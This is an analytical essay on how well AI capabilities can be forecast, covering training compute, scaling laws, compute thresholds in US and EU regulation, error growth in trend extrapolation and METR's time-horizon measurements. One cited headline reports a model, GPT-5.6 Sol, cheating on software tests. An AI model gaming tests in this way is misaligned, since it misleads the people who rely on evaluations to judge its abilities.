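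Training compute fell with GPT-5 even though the model's abilities rose. But Epoch estimates, from projections in the press, that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Spending, the broader indicator, was more reliable in this case, though it gave even less idea of what the next model would be able to do.

Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to apply the new methods to larger models. Outsiders can't yet check this prediction. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there seems to be no public estimate of training compute for that model or any other closed frontier model from 2026.

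### From training compute to prediction error

The link between training compute and prediction error is the most regular in the chain. Researchers describe it with scaling laws, which typically have this form:

prediction error = E + a × C^(−b)

C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are constants fitted to the results of smaller training runs. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute would cut the removable part of the error by about 11%. Developers can therefore train a few small models, fit the curve and predict the error of a much larger one before paying for it.

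Many teams have confirmed such laws for pre-training, as Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. But the constants hold only for a particular way of training. Planners also need to know what a model with a given prediction error will be able to do, because a low error is not in itself useful or dangerous.

### From prediction error to particular abilities

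Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced where predictability is lost. They tested five families of language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's score rose with its training compute at each stage of calculating the score.

They began with the log probability the model assigned to the correct answer, out of everything it might have written. On a benchmark of science questions, this score had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they instead calculated the correct answer's share of the combined probability of the listed answer choices, that figure fell to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

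Scores are harder to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 10% and a tempting wrong one 5%, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives them 20% and 25%, so it gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting how the probability of each wrong answer changes too, and ordinary scaling laws don't cover that.

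These models were fairly small, with at most 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Correlations for single questions are also a severe test. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which results pooled across dozens of benchmarks followed clearer trends. General improvement is therefore easier to forecast than improvement at a particular task.

Lourie and colleagues examined whole tasks instead of single questions. They checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study improved smoothly as prediction error fell. Only 18 (39%) did. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied too much to interpret, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. A sudden jump is the worst case for early warning, because results from smaller models contain no sign of it.

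Experimental details also affected the results. Two research teams had both studied ten of the tasks, and their results showed different trends on three of them. In one of these cases, the trend was missing only because one team's models covered too narrow a range of prediction error. Lourie and colleagues say that their finding applies to current practice and that better methods might overcome some of the difficulties.

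A more recent review, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), describes a somewhat more encouraging result from 2025. Prediction error corresponded closely to ability even when researchers changed a model's size or architecture, provided they kept the pre-training data the same. A developer can meet that condition in its own experiments, but outsiders usually can't because they don't know what data a competitor's next model will learn from.

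Chip orders don't show whether a model will have dangerous abilities or whether those abilities will lead to harm. Even benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of danger. GLM-5.2, for example, was good at detecting software flaws but far behind the best models at exploiting them. Whether a dangerous ability leads to harm depends on who has access to it, what they want and how well their targets can defend themselves.

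### Doing more with the same compute

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, report estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. RAND notes that efficiency gains are hard to forecast, especially when companies keep their techniques secret.

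Uncertainty about this rate makes dates much harder to predict. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, and a capability needs 1,000 times today's compute with current methods. Without efficiency gains, it arrives in about 4.3 years. If the compute needed also falls threefold each year, it arrives in about 2.6 years. If it falls sixtyfold each year, it arrives in about 1.2 years. These rates are only illustrative, but they show that an observer who knew chip deliveries perfectly could still be wrong about the date by years.

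### The dispute over compute thresholds

Governments have already used training compute as a warning signal. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, and requires their developers to test them and report serious incidents. An Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ would take about 10,000 of them running for a year.

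Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. She says the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. For example, Aya 23, a language model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She adds that nobody has justified the specific numbers chosen as thresholds, and that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so a government can't know whether it has set the threshold correctly. She would replace fixed numbers with a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk.

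Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of ability and a cruder one of risk, but they think Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. They argue that a threshold should be a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, and that regulators should generally decide on safeguards only after testing. They value compute because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it, and a developer that reduces it to escape the rules will usually end up with a weaker model. Tests of ability are more informative, but they can't begin until there is a model to test.

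Much of the disagreement disappears if the threshold is used only to select models for further testing, but it can still miss dangerous ones. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, 4 of them dangerous, and a threshold selects 40, including 3 of the dangerous ones. Later tests can clear the 37 harmless models, so these false alarms take some time and money, but the fourth dangerous model never gets tested. Hooker's examples of capable small models are therefore a more serious objection than her point that many large models are harmless.

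Heim and Koessler reply that efficiency improves gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust, and that other rules partly cover dangerous small models. The first point now looks weaker, because the reasoning methods behind GPT-5 cut the necessary pre-training about tenfold in roughly a year. Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to it. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase compute for the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to match it in eight months.

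A fixed threshold also goes out of date, as both sides foresaw. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then in about two years a model trained with 10²⁵ operations can match today's 10²⁶ model. If it falls sixtyfold a year, this takes about seven months. These efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold. But as computing gets cheaper, more developers exceed the threshold with models far behind the frontier, which is a reason to raise it.

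European governments have mostly pressed for a higher threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their companies. Only a handful of models were above the threshold when Hooker was writing, but by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to cross it in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The European Commission had not committed to updating it, according to the same article.

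The same number has since been proposed as a threshold in the United States. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, criticised the threshold in November 2026. He said it was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading frontier models and would burden smaller developers. His 10²⁷ figure is a round number for a group of models, so it doesn't supply the missing estimates for particular ones.

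Recent work has generally kept the filter and tried to add to it. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls training thresholds necessary but not sufficient, partly because they ignore the compute a model uses while answering. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, and instead defines frontier AI as systems whose benchmark performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition is closer to what regulators care about, but they can apply it only once a system exists.

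Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training. This would give regulators some months to prepare tests. It would also show whether a developer will use its new chips for a large training run, which is one of the hardest things for outsiders to determine. They also recommend reviewing the threshold regularly.

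### What a planner can learn from the signal

Data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate where the largest American sites are, who is building them, how much power they will have and when they will open. It dates the start of construction from the first visible clearing of land. It assumes that a building will begin operating about 150 days after it has a roof, unless the cooling or power equipment is late.

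These estimates are useful but imprecise. Epoch AI judges a site's capacity partly from its cooling equipment, and the true cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate. Epoch's *What you need to know about AI data centers* acknowledges that companies use "operational" to mean different things and sometimes abandon their plans. A finished roof is better evidence than an announcement, but it comes much later.

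If planners learn that a developer will open a one-gigawatt site in 18 months, a testing institute can use that time to hire staff and negotiate access to future models, a government can check the site's security, and an electricity company can plan for the load. These preparations make sense whatever the next model turns out to be good at.

More specific preparations need information that the site can't provide. A hospital would want to know whether to expect better attacks on its software, and a health ministry would want to know whether models will soon be able to help someone make a pathogen. The building permits would be the same in either case, and they would also be the same if the developer used the whole site to serve customers with an existing model.

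## How forecast error grows with distance

To estimate when models will reach a particular level of ability, forecasters usually measure ability itself and extend the trend, since building permits don't show the date. Their errors grow the further they extend the trend, and for some kinds of trend, statisticians can calculate how fast the errors grow.

### Why errors accumulate

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made this calculation for the costs of technologies such as transistors and solar panels. They take the logarithm of the cost, which turns a constant percentage fall into a straight line. They then assume that each year's value y is the previous year's plus a constant drift μ and a random shock:

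y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + shock

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. In the basic version, the shocks are independent, average zero and have standard deviation K. The effect of each shock is permanent. If a factory finds a cheaper process this year, next year's change starts from the lower cost.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest value and add τ times the estimated drift, which is the average of the last m yearly changes. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

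- Future shocks add up. The sum of τ independent shocks has a variance of τK².
- The estimated slope is wrong. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ, which gives a variance of τ²K²/m.

Future shocks are independent of the past ones that distorted the slope, so the variances add:

error variance = K² × A, where A = τ + τ²/m

The slope error becomes the larger part once τ exceeds m. With five past changes, A is 1.2 at one year and 7.2 at four years. The typical error is proportional to the square root of A, so it is 2.45 times as large at four years as at one. If the forecaster knew the slope exactly, the error at four years would be twice the error at one year.

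An ordinary straight-line regression makes a different assumption:

y(t) = starting value + μt + shock

In a linear regression model, each year's value scatters around a fixed line, and a good year has no effect on the next. A forecaster who knew the line would make errors of the same size at any distance. One who fits it to six data points makes errors about 1.4 times as large four years ahead as one year ahead. Errors in a random walk grow faster than this, so someone who uses regression on a random walk will give ranges that are much too narrow at long distances.

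AI progress probably has features of both a random walk, in which shocks persist, and a fixed trend with temporary deviations. Developers keep a better training method and apply it to later models, but a lucky score on one test doesn't carry over. For technology costs, the evidence favours the random walk. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, studied costs and cumulative production for 51 products, and their statistical checks generally favoured modelling yearly changes over fitting a line to the levels.

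### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts made as if from a past date. They collected cost series for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. At each past year, they estimated the slope and the volatility K from the previous five changes, then forecast every later year in the series. This gave 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less. They divided each error by the technology's volatility so they could pool errors from products as different as memory chips and Japanese beer.

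The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. The simple model assumes that shocks in successive years are unrelated, whereas in the data a good year tended to follow a good year. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this autocorrelation. A value of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly every distance, and they firmly rejected a value of zero.

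It is less certain that 0.63 describes how the technologies behave, because estimating the parameter directly from the series gave an average of only about 0.25. The higher value may be compensating for something the model lacks, such as changes in slope.

The hindcasts also somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies using each complete series, and a forecaster in the past couldn't have known which ones would keep improving. The 13 they dropped include nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

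### From an error in level to an error in date

An early warning forecasts when a trend will cross a threshold. Dividing the error in the forecast level by the trend's slope gives the approximate error in the crossing date. If a cost falls by 0.5 natural-log units a year (about 39%) and the forecast is wrong by 0.5 units, the crossing comes about a year earlier or later than forecast.

One might expect faster technologies to have more predictable dates, because the same error in level amounts to less time. Farmer and Lafond found, however, that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. Their fitted line is:

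volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

The volatility then equals about 0.8 years of progress for a technology that improves by 0.5 units a year, and about 1.2 years for one that improves by 0.05. The error in years is therefore similar even when speeds differ tenfold. Only five of the 53 technologies improved by more than 0.3 units a year (transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing), so there is little evidence for anything as fast as AI.

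The table applies these results to a technology that improves by 0.5 units a year, with five past changes to learn from. The middle columns give the typical error as a multiple of the error at one year. The last column converts the autocorrelated version into years.

| Years ahead | Straight-line regression | Random walk | Random walk with autocorrelation of 0.63 | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
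| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 years |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 years |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 years |
| 10 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 years |

An event that is four years away on the trend could easily happen in little more than one. The warning therefore gives much less usable lead time than the central forecast suggests, at least for anyone who must be ready before it happens.

Because the estimated time to a threshold is the remaining distance divided by the slope, uncertainty in the slope also usually makes the range of dates extend further on the late side. Suppose a threshold is 4 units away and the slope is 1 unit a year, give or take 0.25. The central estimate is 4 years, but the crossing comes after 3.2 years with the steeper slope and 5.3 years with the shallower one.

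### When the slope changes

The formula assumes that the slope is constant. A structural break, or lasting change in the trend, adds an error that grows in proportion to the time since the break. In Ho and colleagues' fit, for example, the pace of AI progress almost doubled in April 2024. A forecaster who knew the old slope exactly would still have expected later gains to take about twice as long as they did.

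Farmer and Lafond don't model breaks explicitly either, but some of the technologies they studied had them, so the hindcast errors include their effects. They conclude that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. The trend formulas that forecasters use for AI don't account for breaks in this way. METR's extrapolation of time horizons, for instance, assumes a constant doubling time, and a range calculated only from the scatter around one short trend leaves out the chance that the trend will change.

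### Scored forecasts of AI benchmarks

The best-documented early test is a contest that Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up in August 2021. Forecasters on Hypermind, which pays for accurate probabilities, predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt scored the first round in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecasters expected 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. They had considered both results very unlikely. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on video recognition, but somewhat slower on resistance to deliberately misleading images.

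The MATH result was published on the day the forecasts came due. The previous best score was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. That one result raised the best score by roughly as much as they had expected over four years.

Some of the ranges were too narrow because Hypermind's software limited how wide they could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the limit might explain his miss on MMLU but probably not on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a MATH forecast without this limit. Samotsvety put the score that models reached in 2022 at around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

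Some forecasts for the next year were more accurate. Steinhardt registered forecasts in July 2022, and his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters had another month of information, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

Statistical methods have a similarly mixed record. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) fitted a straight line to the ratings that users gave leading models over time, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating those ratings to benchmark scores. Tested on past data from 38 models, the method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. But some test periods lasted only two months, so the tests provide little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

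In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores for January 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports outcomes for the end of 2025, along with the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed by AI Digest about a year earlier. On RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning, a score of 1 matches human experts. Pimpale and colleagues forecast 0.73, the survey median was 1.1, and the best model reached 1.13, although on only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low. Their method did not account for the new reasoning models, and METR, which supplied the RE-Bench scores, had made little effort to improve the performance of the models it tested.

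The table adds two longer-range forecasts of MATH scores. AI experts in a 2022 tournament gave a median forecast of 80% for 2024. Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, posted a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which resolved it at 94.8% at the end of 2024. The tournament's deadline may have been earlier than that, in which case the table overstates the experts' error. Errors in percentage points look small near the top of the scale, so the last column gives them in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers.

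| Forecast | Distance | Expected | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MMLU | about 10 months | 57.1% | about 68% | 0.5 |
| Hypermind, MATH | about 10 months | 12.7% | 50.3% | 1.9 |
| Pimpale and colleagues, software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 11 months | 87% | 80.9% | −0.5 |
| Pimpale and colleagues, hacking contests (Cybench) | 11 months | 66% | 82% | 0.9 |
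| AI Digest survey, Cybench | about 1 year | 62% | 82% | 1.0 |
| Tournament experts, MATH | about 2 years | 80% | 94.8% | 1.5 |
| Hypermind, MATH for June 2025 | nearly 4 years | 52% | at least 94.8% | at least 2.8 |

The errors tend to grow with distance. But both long forecasts concern the same benchmark, and the jump of June 2022 accounts for much of both Hypermind's four-year miss and its ten-month miss. Seven overlapping forecasts can't show whether errors in AI forecasting follow the formula for A.

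Six of the seven forecasts were also too low, whereas in the random-walk model overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, likewise found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. Accelerating progress could explain these underestimates, but forecasters may simply have been too cautious.

The contest forecasters' error looks less unusual when measured in years. They expected MATH scores to pass 50% around June 2025, and the scores did so three years earlier. In the technology hindcasts, the typical error for forecasts made four years ahead is 2.7 years. The hindcasts cover costs rather than test scores, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it suggests that the forecasters' main mistake was giving ranges that were too narrow, such as roughly 40% to 60% for 2025.

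A forecast range can be correct but too wide to be much use to planners. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. Models did so by the end of 2025, at least a year before the central date but within the nearly eight-year range. The forecast date also depended on how the event was defined. For a score of 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, the method gave a date of March 2026 with the best publicly known tools and prompts, and January 2028 with a simple standard set-up.

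So far, there is little evidence that knowing the inputs narrows such ranges. In Pimpale and colleagues' tests, two-step forecasts from a model's release date were more accurate than those from its training compute. For technology costs, Lafond and colleagues found that forecasts using future production, which they assumed to be known exactly, did about as well as forecasts from the date alone. Production had grown so smoothly that it added little information. Compute could become more informative if its growth stopped being smooth, because a forecast from dates alone would miss the change.

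A forecast can also start from an outdated measurement. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach on METR's benchmark by the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong forecasting record) 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, up from a previous best of 1.5. Measured in doublings, that increase was almost 90% of the growth the median expert expected by the end of the year.

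This can't yet count as a wrong forecast, because the question runs to the end of the year and the medians were published without ranges to check. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, before the survey opened, so the panel was partly forecasting the score of a model that already existed. The jump therefore doesn't reflect eight months of unforeseen progress. The formula for A takes the current level as known, but the latest published figure for AI may already be out of date when the forecast is made, which adds an error even at a distance of zero.

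## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known trend in measured AI ability is METR's time horizon, which expresses the length of tasks as the time skilled humans take to do them. People can easily picture a month of work, so a forecast of when models will reach a one-month horizon sounds precise. How much warning the forecast gives depends on how METR measures horizons, which past models the forecaster extrapolates from, and what a one-month horizon would allow a model to do.

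### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out a script from four file names, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Software scores every attempt. The researchers timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers had to estimate.

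Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and the researchers fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, t is how long the task takes a person, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h the odds are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 5 hours and a β of 0.77, for example, a model should succeed at 78% of one-hour tasks and 26% of 20-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

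### From a trend to a date

Horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, and found that horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Such a trend gives a date directly:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

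The paper's target was a task length of one working month, or 167 hours. Its central forecast for reaching that target was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide, though it puts the late end at mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another. Extrapolating from o3's 110 minutes would give the end of 2028 instead, because o3 was above the fitted line.

The interval came from repeating the calculation 10,000 times for each of several sources of noise, such as the choice of tasks and models. It excludes future changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues say account for most of their uncertainty. They also reported that extrapolating the 2024–2025 trend alone gave a date of 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in a trend line fitted to seven models.

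By January 2026 there were more models to measure, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks and gave a doubling time for each of three periods. The longest horizon in its table was 320 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Reaching 167 hours would take about five more doublings. The dates below are calculated from those figures, with a working week and a working year added for comparison.

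| Models included | Doubling time | 40 hours | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | June 2027 | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | December 2026 | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | August 2026 | February 2027 | December 2027 |

The choice of period moves the one-month date by about 17 months. The starting value is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which puts the one-month date between April 2027 and January 2028 at the middle doubling time. The mix of tasks affects the date too. On the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would delay the earliest one-month date by about three months.

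The data don't clearly support one row over the others. The longest period includes the most models, but much of it predates current training methods, and forecasters disagree about whether the trend changed in 2024. Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that the measurements fit curves of different shapes. In October, Malo, Yu and Qiu re-estimated the trend since 2023 in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) and got a doubling time of about 129 days, so the estimate in the middle row has at least been stable. They call their projections an extrapolation, not a forecast.

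### How the 2025 trend has fared

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. At one doubling every 207 days, the best model of February 2026 should have had a horizon of about 3.2 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, which the trend would not have reached until March 2027, roughly 13 months later.

The 12-hour figure includes a correction to METR's fitting procedure, but the 60- and 320-minute figures come from the uncorrected January table. Until 3 March 2026, the procedure included a penalty that made the success curves slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reads values from METR's data file, gives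 about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 after the correction. Starting from that value with the same doubling times would delay the dates in the table by less than a month.

Other choices matter more than the correction. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, about 8 months ahead of the trend. High scores on a few research-engineering tasks account for most of the difference. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. The 95% interval that Metavert lists for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, or 5 to 29 months ahead of the trend. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, also questions whether the model could be a year ahead, arguing that the test is too noisy to show trends over short periods. The evidence that progress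 beat the 2025 trend is fairly good, but the size of the lead is very uncertain.

People who work with the data were also surprised. In January 2026, when the old trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December, METR's Ajeya Cotra made forecasts for the year. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

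A forecast based on a separate set of tasks was wrong in a similar way. These tasks measure horizons when models must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, their developers forecast a horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September they estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*.

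Thomas Kwa defended the 2025 paper in a January 2026 note for METR. He wrote that many readers overstate the precision of individual horizons, and that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He considered the important results to be the long-run slope of one doubling every six or seven months and the date it implied for a one-month horizon, 2030. But he also wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, which is a doubling about every three and a half months. The long-run slope may describe 2019 to 2025 well and still be a poor guide to when the next few doublings will come.

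Another objection, made in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, is that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of people. Kwa answers that the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even sizeable errors in the times barely change the doubling time. This is convincing for the whole period since 2019 but weaker for recent progress, because only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that systematic errors in the times for long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

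### Which horizon would be dangerous

An accurate forecast of when AI will reach a 167-hour (one-month) horizon would not establish when AI becomes dangerous. Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, and partly because an AI that beat most experts given a month to work could write large applications and make scientific discoveries. They say only that they can't rule out catastrophic harm from a system with a one-month horizon. Someone who thinks the danger starts at a week, or at a year, needs a different column of the table, and on the slowest trend the dates in those two columns are three years apart.

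The required reliability also changes the date. In the 2025 paper, horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, so a one-month horizon at 80% would come 6 to 17 months later than one at 50%, depending on the doubling time. The two horizons don't always grow at the same rate. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from 4.9 to 12 hours, while the 80% horizon rose from about 49 to 70 minutes, though the intervals were wide and overlapped. Moss thinks the published 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude, and a statistician who works with METR agreed with his way of calculating them.

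A company that can't check a model's work may need success rates above 98%. Kwa estimates that measuring horizons at 99% would take about 300 diverse tasks in each length range, more than METR's entire set. A hacker who can try again after each failure could do harm with a much less reliable model, although retrying helps less than one would expect from a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Unlimited retries would therefore solve about two-thirds of such tasks.

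Most of METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, because they are self-contained and software can check the result. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, though they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. The gap between kinds of work can be much larger. Kwa reports that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter.

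The time a task takes a person depends on who does it. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for long projects, which nobody has tested, a 167-hour task would take someone familiar with the code between 9 and 33 hours.

OpenAI's internal data suggest how large the gap between test results and real work may be. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably no more than about three hours, while the best models could complete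 far longer tasks on METR's tests. The comparison is rough because OpenAI and METR define success differently.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data, that real-world horizons are also growing much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His comparison uses the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Growth looks faster at lower success rates, since agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Planners worried about fully automated research should probably give Naam's figures more weight than the benchmark trend. His figures are less relevant to hacking, where a model can often check whether an attack has worked.

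### Equal multiples, unequal steps

Extrapolating the trend treats every doubling as a step of the same size. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this in October with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that the logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. They allowed a curve instead:

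log-odds of success = model's ability − β × f(log task length)

The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI, with a shape fitted to the data. It is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

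The curved version predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight-line version did on all 12 measures tried. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the two versions give nearly the same results. The reanalysis therefore barely changes the crossing dates above, and Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the finding of exponential growth.

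Their warning concerns tasks of more than 30 hours, but METR's set had no tasks that long. Difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that point. Suppose it were flat from 30 to 450 hours, a fifteenfold range like that of the flat stretch they found. One modest improvement could then raise models' horizons from less than a working week to well over a working month, perhaps in a single release, and the expected year or so of notice would disappear. If difficulty rose steeply instead, horizons would stall and a warning with a deadline would be a false alarm.

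### When models outgrow the test

A test can measure horizons only up to about the length of its longest tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR marks estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. Near that limit, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. In one check, METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its performance. The few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

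Results on even the hardest tasks can differ little between models with very different horizons. If β is 0.6, roughly the value for Opus 4.6, a model with an 80-hour horizon should pass an average of 3.5 out of five 20-hour tasks. A model with a 160-hour horizon should pass 3.9, so doubling ability, by METR's measure, changes the expected result by less than half a task.

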